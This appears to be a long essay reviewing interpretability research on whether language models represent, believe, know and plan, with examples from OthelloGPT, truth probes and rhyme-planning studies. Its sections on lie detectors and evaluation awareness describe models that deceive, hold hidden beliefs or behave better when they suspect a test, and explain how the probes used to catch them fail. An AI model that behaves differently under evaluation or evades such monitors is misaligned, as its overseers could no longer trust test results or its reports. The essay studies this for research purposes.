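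The claim that OthelloGPT linearly represents the board is therefore true if "the board" means which squares are "mine" (the player to move) and "yours" (the opponent), but false if it means which are black and white. The two descriptions are equivalent once you know whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a physics model with a neuron that stores the squared distance between two objects. The model represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravity.

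The experiments favour the labels "mine" and "yours", so the choice wasn't arbitrary. But they don't settle whether a linear representation of the board has to be linear in the variables people normally use. The case also shows that a failed linear probe proves little. A team that ran iterative null space projection with black and white as its labels could have found little colour information to remove and wrongly concluded that the network ignores disc colour.

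A theory of content based on information alone doesn't favour either description of the discs, by colour or as "mine" and "yours", because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. A theory based on function gives a reason to prefer "mine" and "yours". Othello's rules treat the two players alike, so whether a move is legal depends on whose discs are whose, not on their colours. There is also evidence of structural correspondence. When Li and colleagues plotted the directions their probes used for each square, neighbouring squares formed a shape resembling the board's grid. But the random network also produced a jumbled version of the grid, which supports Williams's caution about relying on structure alone.

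By Harding's criteria, the evidence for information is strong and the evidence for use is good, though the edits may have disturbed properties nobody checked. The evidence on misrepresentation is more artificial, because researchers made the network act as if the board were different. A closer match to her test would start from a mistake the network made on its own. Researchers would find an illegal move, look for a square the network represents incorrectly, correct that representation and see whether the network then chooses a legal move. The version of the network that Li and colleagues trained on championship games would be a good subject, because 5.17% of its top choices were illegal.

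### Many small rules or a model of the board

Other researchers doubt that OthelloGPT has a world model in any demanding sense. The post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports evidence that the network computes the state of the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, if the opponent has just played C4 and already holds E4, one rule might assign the disc between them on D4 to the opponent. The evidence doesn't rule out a single compact algorithm alongside these rules, but according to the post there probably isn't one.

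This doesn't contradict the probe results, since the rules described in the post produce a representation of the board. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "world model". Li and colleagues define world models as understandable models of the process that produces the training sequences, which suggests that a world model would include how moves change the board. Their probes and edits mostly test the weaker claim that the network represents the current state of the board and uses it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the network as learning a hidden model of both the rules and the board. Someone can accept that the network represents the board and still doubt that it represents the rules in any general form.

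One reply is that a collection of local rules may be what a board-updating procedure looks like in this kind of network. A person would replay the game one move at a time, but a transformer has no loop. Nanda and colleagues note that replaying the game this way would take a layer for each move, up to 60 in the longest game, and OthelloGPT has eight layers. A reader of the heuristics post argued that the network's approach might be close to optimal for its architecture. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) also combines the two views. It looks for neurons that follow rules in a network it describes as first updating a board and then using that board to predict moves.

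The edits that produced impossible boards only partly support this reply. They show that the step from board to legal moves works in unfamiliar positions. They provide little evidence about the step from moves to board, which the heuristics post examined, because the researchers set the altered square themselves.

The network doesn't always seem to use its representation of the board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found correct legal moves at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made each move legal. Late in the game, most squares are full and any empty one is more likely to be playable, so simpler rules may be enough. But editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these positions, leaving 0.112 errors on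 average, compared with 1.988 without an edit. They suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task.

A stricter, behavioural standard is that a network with a sound model of the game should make the same predictions whenever two sequences of moves lead to the same board with the same player to move. Exactly the same moves are legal in both cases. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of rule violations in OthelloGPT, cites a 2024 paper by Vafa and colleagues that takes this kind of approach, "Evaluating the world model implicit in a generative model". The 0.01% error rate doesn't establish this kind of consistency, because it measures only how often the network's top choice is illegal. A network could always pick a legal move and still rank the alternatives differently after two routes to the same position.

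It is also unclear what counts as the "world" that a model represents. Every fact about an Othello board follows from the list of moves, so a representation of the board is equally a representation of a complicated property of the text. OthelloGPT therefore can't show whether language models represent things beyond the words they are trained on. Harding avoids the issue by defining representation relative to a chosen task, and Yetman stays neutral on it. Williams argues that models trained only on text may represent the real world, and that whether they do is an open empirical question.

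## What it takes for a model to know or believe something

Saying that a model knows or believes something is a stronger claim than saying that the model represents it. Believing something means taking it to be true and being guided by it in what one does, and a belief can turn out to be wrong. Researchers look for such states in language models to compare them with what the models write. If a model writes "The bridge is safe" while an internal state marks the statement as false, it may be deceiving its user, but if it has no such state, it may have made a mistake.

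Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argue in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that a language model needs some internal notion of truth to predict text well. For example, a text that says the sun orbits the Earth will often go on to call this a past misconception, while one that says the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to move on to other planets. Such a model can still write falsehoods, because it commits to each word before choosing the next. Few true endings remain after "Pluto is the smallest", and GPT-4 wrongly completed the sentence by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system.

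### Probes for true statements

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by replacing a value in a true statement with another from the same table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They recorded a model's activations as it processed each statement, then trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from those activations, using five topics for training and the sixth for testing. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, two models from Meta, compared with about 50% for guessing. The same classifier reached only 54% with activations from BERT, which suggests that the wording of the statements doesn't explain the result.

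Azaria and Mitchell put "knows" and "believes" in quotation marks in the body of the paper but use no quotation marks in the title. The title also mentions lying, although the researchers supplied most of the statements and did not ask the models to deceive anyone. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, the probe's accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. The probe labeled about 70% of these sentences true, when only about half were. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that it may have labeled any plausible sentence true. Raising the threshold for "true" increased accuracy to between 65% and 71%.

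A probe that detects plausibility would be useful, but it wouldn't show what a model believes. To test whether probes of this kind track truth, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and negated the statements, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Depending on the layer, the probes were right about 81–83% of the original scientific facts but only 37–41% of the negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Probes that ignored "not" would have been right about less than 20% of the negated statements, so these probes did respond to negation, but not in the way a truth detector should.

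Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some other property that correlated with truth in the training data.

### Searching for beliefs without labels

The labels used to train these probes record what researchers take to be true, which may differ from what the model takes to be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that doesn't need labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

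For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers make one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". They record the model's activations for both and subtract the average activation of each group, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting the words "Yes" and "No". The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

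L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could meet this condition by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ doesn't change the loss, so the loss can't determine whether a high probability means true or false. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy for whichever of the two labellings was more accurate.

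Burns and colleagues found that CCS was 71.2% accurate on average across five models and ten datasets. Picking the answer to which the model gave the higher probability, after correcting for any general bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA's activations was 82.1% before and 83.8% after, which suggests that the model still knew some of the answers it got wrong.

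However, nothing in the CCS loss is specific to knowledge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when a question contains an even number of letters, and do the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities then add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is zero. A second proof, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. For any such probe and any way of sorting the questions, there is another probe that sorts them that way and has exactly the same loss.

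These proofs show that the unwanted probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. In one, CCS and two simpler methods had to sort film reviews into positive and negative without labels. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. The simpler methods and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and some of the CCS probes did so perfectly. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values.

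A more realistic version added the opinion of a character, Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Another test used a prompt in which Alice dislikes capitalism and so always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. The prompt didn't include her answer for the text being classified. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes still gave the answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic.

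Farquhar and colleagues point out that their results also don't show that these probes found Alice's beliefs instead of the model's. When the prompt states Alice's opinion, the probe may only be detecting whether the word she used matches the one at the end of the prompt.

Burns has suggested in response to this kind of worry that only a few properties inside a model will look like truth, so researchers could list them and work out which one is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such properties, because a model can better predict internet text by tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own.

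The proofs show that consistency alone doesn't identify knowledge. CCS did recover correct answers that UnifiedQA had stopped giving, but it may have worked there because correctness happened to be the most prominent difference between the two texts. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS's predictions largely agreed with those of a standard method that ignores consistency.

### Four criteria for belief

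If neither labels nor consistency is enough to identify a belief, researchers need to specify other criteria. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The better a state meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

Accuracy requires that what researchers decode from the state is mostly true on subjects where they expect the model to be right, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy can't be the only test, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is well settled. Among those statements, truth almost always coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists.

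Coherence requires the state to be consistent across sentences related by logic or meaning. A model that believes "Paris is in France" should disbelieve "Paris is not in France", and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change whether the model believes it. Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the state as a belief when it produces its output.

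It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation of a belief than one of grammar, where researchers can predict how an edit should change the next word. A truthful model and a deceptive one would both benefit from more accurate beliefs, but they would write different things. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for cases where the right action is clear. Suppose a user who is going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the model recommends the umbrella, but switches to the newspaper when researchers edit its activations to mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, that is evidence that the model uses the representation they edited.

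The table applies the four criteria to the probe that Levinstein and Herrmann trained on the last layer of LLaMA 30b.

| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% to 97% on seven sets of ordinary statements, each left out of training | Passes on these statements |
| Coherence | 41% on negated facts, or 53% after training on other negations | Fails |
| Uniformity | Better than chance on every subject, but much weaker on animals and companies than on capital cities | Passes in part |
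| Use | The method reads activations without changing them | Not tested |

A team could report that LLaMA 30b has beliefs about astronomy if it required only accuracy, but not if it also required coherence. Either conclusion applies only to the state that the probe picks out, and the probe might have missed a better candidate for a belief elsewhere in the model.

Later work found stronger candidates. According to Williams and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark built new datasets in response to the failures on negation and used interventions to check whether the states they found affected the output. In one test, they asked a model whether a statement was true and edited the part of its activations that seemed to mark the statement as true, so that this part marked the statement as false. If edits like this consistently make a model's answers worse, the model was probably using that information.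 *Truth is Universal* (2024), another study of lie detection, says that researchers now have compelling evidence that language models represent truthfulness linearly.

However, this evidence is stronger for use than for uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions for closely related statements, such as affirmative and negated statements about cities. Marks and Tegmark considered the possibility that models have no single truth feature and track truth separately for different types of statement. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) ran Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on transformed versions of the statements. It goes further and attributes representations of truthfulness to superficial resemblance.

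Whether a lack of uniformity matters depends on why you want to find beliefs. A monitoring tool has to work on subjects where nobody has labelled the answers, so it needs one method that works across subjects. But a model could track truth in several ways and still act sensibly on all of them. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single belief-like representation. They describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement that will change as methods improve. For example, probes work better at later layers for more complex sentences, but if researchers knew which layer to use for each kind of sentence, they could call the whole system uniform.

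Requiring accuracy is also partly a choice. A model trained mostly on false text might draw sensible conclusions from it, and some philosophers would ask only that its beliefs be reasonable given its evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein chose accuracy because it is easier to test and does more to explain success, but they allow that reasonableness might suit models trained on specially made data. The choice matters for safety research, which often trains models to hold particular false beliefs. An accuracy requirement applied to the subject of that training would not count those as beliefs.

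Other philosophers would infer a model's beliefs from its choices alone, as decision theorists infer people's beliefs from choices such as which bets they accept. Herrmann and Levinstein think this won't work well for language models, which have no clear preferences, can't collect winnings and do little except write text. Their argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because AI agents now carry out long tasks, where a false belief about a file or an experiment can show up in what they do next.

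Some researchers reject the search for beliefs in language models because the models only predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann answer that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success rather than for true beliefs, but humans still track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models do the same.

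### Whose belief a probe detects

Even a state that met all four criteria might not be the model's own belief. A language model can write as a conspiracy theorist, and to do this well it has to track what a conspiracy theorist would say. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality. Many of the probes failed, especially at telling correct answers from incorrect ones given by the same character.

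Researchers who say "the model believes" something have to decide whether they mean the character it is currently playing or something that stays the same across characters. For example, if a model is playing a conspiracy theorist and a probe classifies the character's false claims as true, the probe has failed to detect falsehoods but may have correctly identified what the character believes. The helpful assistant that most people talk to is arguably also a character, so the same choice arises in ordinary conversations.

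To test a lie detector properly, researchers need models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs. It confirmed these beliefs by examining the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, and by checking that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. Two probes and a method based on output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were simply told to lie. The best detector was a separate AI model that read the chains of thought, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

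Cooney notes that this comparison partly favours the AI reader, because his way of verifying beliefs selects beliefs that appear in the chain of thought. A different detector might have performed best if he had verified them another way. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

Other researchers avoid the problem by choosing a simpler definition. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. This definition treats a model's belief as its usual answer, which is easy to measure but can't identify a model that always gives the same false answer while its internal states mark that answer as false. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some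 models can mislead people without saying anything false, so a truth probe isn't a general detector of deception.

### What counts as knowing

Knowing something requires more than believing it, because what is known must also be true. Philosophers usually add further requirements, traditionally that the belief be justified, which rules out lucky guesses. Machine learning researchers often use a weaker standard. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, use "knowledge" as shorthand for information about the world encoded in a model's weights. They leave open whether models really know or believe anything, because they are interested in whatever makes the models' predictions successful.

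Philosophers have a similar idea called tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it, such as a native speaker's knowledge of grammar. If tacit knowledge counts, a model can know something that it never manages to say, but not if knowing something means being able to answer questions about it.

Azaria and Mitchell's results show how much the choice of standard matters. When they asked OPT-6.7b whether statements were true, its accuracy never exceeded 52%. Giving it three or five examples from the same topic raised the average to only about 54%. A probe on the same model's activations was right 71% of the time. The model therefore knew quite a lot about these topics if knowing means having decodable information, but barely anything if it means answering correctly when asked.

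A third option is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to two statements. OPT-6.7b gave "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". The probe rated the first statement 0.03 and the second 0.90. Shorter sentences tend to get higher probabilities, so the model didn't necessarily think that people can live without water. Azaria and Mitchell corrected for this by comparing the probability of the same statement after "It is true that" and after "It is false that". This method was right 56% of the time.

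The probe was trained on thousands of labelled statements, while OPT-6.7b was given five at most. Some of the difference in their results may therefore reflect how much help each method received, rather than knowledge that the model had but didn't express. The probe wasn't just memorising labels, since it reached 86% accuracy on its training data with the real labels and only 63% when the researchers shuffled them. Even so, researchers have to decide how much help a probe can receive before the knowledge belongs to the probe and not to the model. Teachers face a similar choice when a student recognises the right answer on a multiple-choice test but could not have produced it.

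The wording of the prompt also matters. Farquhar and colleagues tested their methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The methods did better on Chinchilla when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally and not to fall for myths. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these instructions should have made no difference if the methods were detecting knowledge. One could reply that the instructions left the model's knowledge unchanged but changed the question it was answering, from what people say to what is true. Even then, there is no principled way to choose the prompt that reveals what the model knows.

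### Knowing its own states

Some researchers study whether models know about their own internal states, which they call introspection. Williams and colleagues describe how the standard of evidence has changed. Early studies measured only whether a model's statements about itself were accurate. Accuracy isn't enough to show introspection, because models are trained on a lot of text about language models and could work out many of the answers without access to their own states.

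A stricter definition requires a model to have an advantage over outside observers. In a 2025 study, Binder and colleagues tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. A model could predict its own behaviour accurately and still fail this test if the second model could learn to predict it equally well from those outputs.

In 2025, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, injected states into a model by changing its activations and tested whether it could report them. Lederman and Mahowald replied in 2026 that such results could show either of two abilities. A model might notice that something has interfered with its internal states without knowing what was injected, or it might have direct access to the content of the injected state. They argue that Lindsey's results establish only the first ability, and Williams and colleagues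 agree.

Suppose researchers inject a direction for "bread" and the model reports that it notices an unusual thought about bread. The model may still not know what they injected, because adding a direction for bread also makes a model more likely to write about bread, whatever the question. It may have detected that something was odd, then named bread only because of this effect. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the model named bread because it had detected the injected state.

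Both sides can accept that the model detected something, but they disagree about what to call it. The claim that a model can detect some changes to its own activations is much narrower than the claim that it knows what it is thinking. Only the second claim implies that people could learn about a model's thoughts by asking it.

### Knowing that it is being tested

Researchers call a model's knowledge that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". It matters in practice because if a model behaves better during tests, the results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use. Researchers can look for remarks such as "this looks like a test" in the model's chain of thought, or train a probe to separate test prompts from ordinary requests.

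Probes meant to detect whether a model treats a prompt as a test have the same problems as truth probes. Test prompts often have tidy scenarios, invented company names or unusual formatting, and a probe could be detecting these features instead. Researchers could check this by running the probe on prompts from real users that share these features, just as Levinstein and Herrmann used negation to check whether their probes followed truth. They could also edit the direction the probe found. If the model then behaved differently, that would be evidence that it uses the direction.

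A remark in the chain of thought is more direct evidence, but the model may mention the possibility of a test and then ignore it, or it may be playing a suspicious character. It may also suspect that every prompt is a test. Such a model would identify every real test, so a report that a model identified 90% of tests means little without its rate of false alarms on ordinary requests.

If a model correctly identified 90% of tests but also mistook 60% of ordinary requests for tests, it would be fair to say that it often suspects it is being tested, but misleading to say that it knows, even when it is right. If it mistook only 2% of ordinary requests for tests, "knows" would be easier to defend, at least for someone who thinks reliably telling the two apart is enough. Someone who also expects knowledge to guide behaviour would want to see whether the model acts differently when it thinks it is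 being tested.

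## What it takes for a model to plan

Planning requires more than acting on knowledge one step at a time, because a planner picks early steps for what they lead to later. Readers can rarely tell from a text alone whether a language model planned it, since a series of good local choices can also produce a coherent paragraph. Some models write out a list of steps before they start, and anyone can read that plan. It is less clear whether models also plan without writing anything down, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) calls latent planning.

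### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

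The model could have improvised this line, fitting each word to the ones before and choosing a rhyme only at the end, or it could have picked "rabbit" at the start and written a line that led there. Lindsey and colleagues expected it to improvise.

The researchers built a replacement model to trace where "rabbit" came from. It is a copy of Claude in which 30 million learned items stand in for the MLPs. These items resemble those in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, but they are trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs instead of rebuilding a single activation. The researchers then graphed how the items affected one another on this prompt and traced "rabbit" back to the line break after the first line. The word "it" had activated items for rhyming sounds, which in turn activated items for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model wrote any of the second line.

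The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" items, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In another test, they suppressed both candidates and added an item for "green" taken from another poem. This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. They also looked at where the word "like" came from and found that the "rabbit" items had activated items for comparisons, which respond before phrases such as "like a".

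Finally, they injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "night". If each poem received each word once, 70% is 35 lines out of 50. One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the success rate may depend on whether a near-synonym counts, and the injected item may stand for rabbits in general rather than the word "rabbit".

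The injections show that a word represented at the line break can shape a whole line, but not how often the model writes this way without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found items for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or the replacement model may have lacked the right items. They also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases are a biased sample.

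The replacement model also has gaps. It doesn't reproduce Claude's activations exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add a correction they can't interpret. It also copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them, so the graph can't show why later words attend to the line break. Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is guaranteed, because the method holds activations at their edited values up to a chosen layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what Claude writes, which this problem doesn't affect.

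### Five definitions of planning

Researchers can accept all of these results and still disagree about whether Claude planned the line. The table lists five definitions of planning, from weakest to strongest. Interpretability researchers have used the first three. The last two draw on what people ordinarily expect of someone who plans.

| A model plans if… | Evidence that would show it | Result for the couplet |
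|---|---|---|
| Information about a later word is present early | Researchers can find the word in the activations before the model writes it | Met |
| That information causes the later word | Editing it changes the later word | Met |
| It also shapes the words in between so that they suit the later word | Editing it produces a different line that leads to the new ending | Met in the published examples |
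| The model compares alternatives by their consequences | Editing the expected result of one option changes the choice | Not shown |
| The model keeps its goal when something blocks the route | The model reaches the same goal another way | Weak and mixed evidence |

Hanna and Ameisen argue that the first definition is too weak. A model that always continues 0, 2, 4, 6 the same way would meet it, since a probe could predict many of its future tokens, but counting in twos takes no planning. They also require more than the second definition does. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and immediately activates an item for "Austin". Deleting that item might stop the model from writing "Austin" two words later, but it would not change the word in between, "is", which the model would have written whatever the capital was.

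They therefore require both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that fits the word. Claude's couplet meets both conditions because the "rabbit" items caused the model to write both the word "rabbit" and the comparison leading up to it.

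The evidence is much weaker for the fourth definition. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model considers multiple possibilities, and two candidates were active at the line break. But the choice may have depended only on how strongly each was active, as it always does among likely next words, without the model estimating how good a line each would make. To show that the model compares candidates, researchers would have to find such an estimate and change the model's choice by editing it.

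It is harder to tell whether Claude kept a goal. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model still rhymed by using "habit", which looks like pursuing the same goal with a different word. But "habit" was already active, so the model may just have fallen back on its second candidate. When the researchers injected "green", the model gave up the rhyme after lines ending in "light" and "fall". This suggests that it did not keep the goal, although the test was harsh because the researchers had forced the new word on it.

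A fairer test would change the text rather than the activations. Researchers could insert into the second line a few words that make "rabbit" an awkward ending, then see whether the model still reaches a rhyme. Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers overlook many uses of behavioural tests, including testing edge cases and how a system breaks down.

### The same task in other models

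In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) first defined planning and built a partly automated test for it. They then gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, which produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

Their definition has two parts. First, a dictionary item with direction W must encode a later word, meaning that the word is among the K words whose scores W raises most. Second, the item must influence the text leading up to that word. To test this, the researchers replace the activation h with h − αW, where α sets the strength of the edit, and have the model write the rest again. The edit must change the next word and at least one word between it and the planned word, and it must remove the planned word from the output.

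No item met both conditions anywhere in Gemma's line. The items for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues concluded that Gemma improvised.

This is good evidence that Gemma handled the line differently from Claude, though the search could also have missed a plan because the dictionaries had no item for it. The Gemma dictionaries had about 16,000 items for each of the model's 26 layers, or roughly 400,000 in total, compared with 30 million for Claude. Claude is probably a much larger model and may need more items, but the two searches still weren't equally thorough.

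The same model, Gemma, did plan some of its code by this definition. In one task, it had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. An item for "sort" was active just before the first line of code, and suppressing it made the model write a different program, which never sorted the digits and failed the tests. Gemma improvised on other tasks, and sometimes on neighbouring words of the same program.

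Another of their examples shows how a definition like this can count too much as planning. The task was to find the nth tetrahedral number, and the model used the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" back to an item active on the word "find" in the instructions. A model like Gemma can use only the words it has already processed. If the instructions say "find the n-th tetrahedral number" in that order, the words specifying the number come after "find", so the item can't have held a plan for this formula. Suppressing the item did remove the "2" and lead to a wrong program, but it may have had some other role that the edit disturbed.

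Nainani and colleagues don't claim that their definition is complete. They set a case aside as "can't say" if the edit makes the model write nonsense, or if the planned word already appears in the prompt, because the item may then only be tracking the prompt.

### Planning and model size

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. Their simplest task requires planning only one word ahead. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to write "an" before it writes "accountant". All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest always wrote "a", even where "an" was correct, and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct.

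The models had internal items for the planned word, such as "accountant", that were active before the models wrote "a" or "an". Removing these items made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying the items' activations by five made "an" much more likely. Neither edit had much effect where "a" was correct, perhaps because the models write "a" unless something triggers "an".

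The models might have stored "an accountant" as a single phrase, in which case producing it involves no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also chose between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where a stored phrase is a less likely explanation. They also checked whether the "accountant" items raise the score of "an" directly, as a quirk of the items' directions. The edits did much less when they froze all the other items so that only direct effects remained, which suggests that the "accountant" items work partly through other items that choose the article.

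Couplets gave a different result. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but mostly without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end of the second line, items that detect the end of a line of verse made it attend to the end of the first line and copy the rhyming sound. *What's the plan?* (2026), which compares planning across a wider range of models, points out that rhyming takes only a limited ability to plan and that fairly simple poetry programs have done it well.

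Hanna and Ameisen then swapped the items for one rhyming sound with items for another at the end of the first line. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, so these items helped cause the ending. The edits also changed words in the middle of the second line. To test whether those words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the changed one and asked the model to finish each, while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model found the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the changed words had not made that rhyme more likely.

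Qwen's lines meet the first of two similar definitions of planning but not the second. Nainani and colleagues require the words before the ending to change, while Hanna and Ameisen require them to change in a way that suits the ending. The second definition is closer to what people mean by planning, because almost any strong edit early in a line will change some of the words that follow. It is also harder to test, since someone has to decide what makes a context suit a word. Lindsey and colleagues support the claim for Claude mainly with example lines, and their 70% figure covers only the endings.

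The largest Qwen models showed a few signs of preparing short phrases. In a small minority of couplets, an item for a specific word such as "night" was active early enough to help produce "in the night". When the researchers used such items to steer the models in short stories, the larger models were more likely to write a whole phrase that fitted the word.

Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, also found that whether a model counts as planning depends on the definition. They tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a linear probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and the signal grew stronger with size. Activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. Planning is therefore widespread and increases with size if it only requires early information about the ending, but only one of their models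 planned at the line break if that information must also cause the ending.

### Preparing on purpose or by accident

A model can contain information about a later word early for two reasons. Training may have rewarded the model for preparing it, because the error on later words also adjusts how the network processes earlier ones. Or the information may help predict the next word and happen to be useful again later. In the carrot couplet, representing "rabbit" early could help a model start its line with "His hunger" and also end it with "rabbit".

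One way to separate these explanations is to look for information that doesn't help with the next word. Hanna and Ameisen mention a 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues that focuses on such cases. A rhyme stored at the line break and left unused until the last word would be a clear case of preparing ahead, but it wouldn't meet Hanna and Ameisen's own definition of backward planning, because it would have no effect on the words in between.

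Training may even discourage backward planning in these models. In the first stage of training, a model predicts each word of a text that someone else wrote. If it fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an" before the next prediction, so the mistake does little harm. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own words. They also think models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with the common ones. Finding a plan for "an" is therefore weak evidence about whether the same model plans an argument or a deception.

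Games are a clearer setting for testing the stronger definitions, and Nainani and colleagues note that researchers have already probed for future moves in chess and Sokoban. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish. Researchers can calculate the consequences of each option. They can also block a corridor halfway through a level and see whether the agent finds another way to the same square. Decoding the agent's next few moves would satisfy only the weakest definition, because an agent with a fixed habit also has predictable moves. If the agent changed course after the corridor closed, that would be behavioural evidence that it keeps a goal, and researchers could then look for the internal state responsible.

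### Plans and intentions

Having a plan differs from having an intention, since someone can work out exactly how they would rob a bank without intending to do it. In "Intention-like representations in language models?", the philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether language models have anything like intentions. The abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, describes the result as mixed. Williams explains the argument on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, in *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*.

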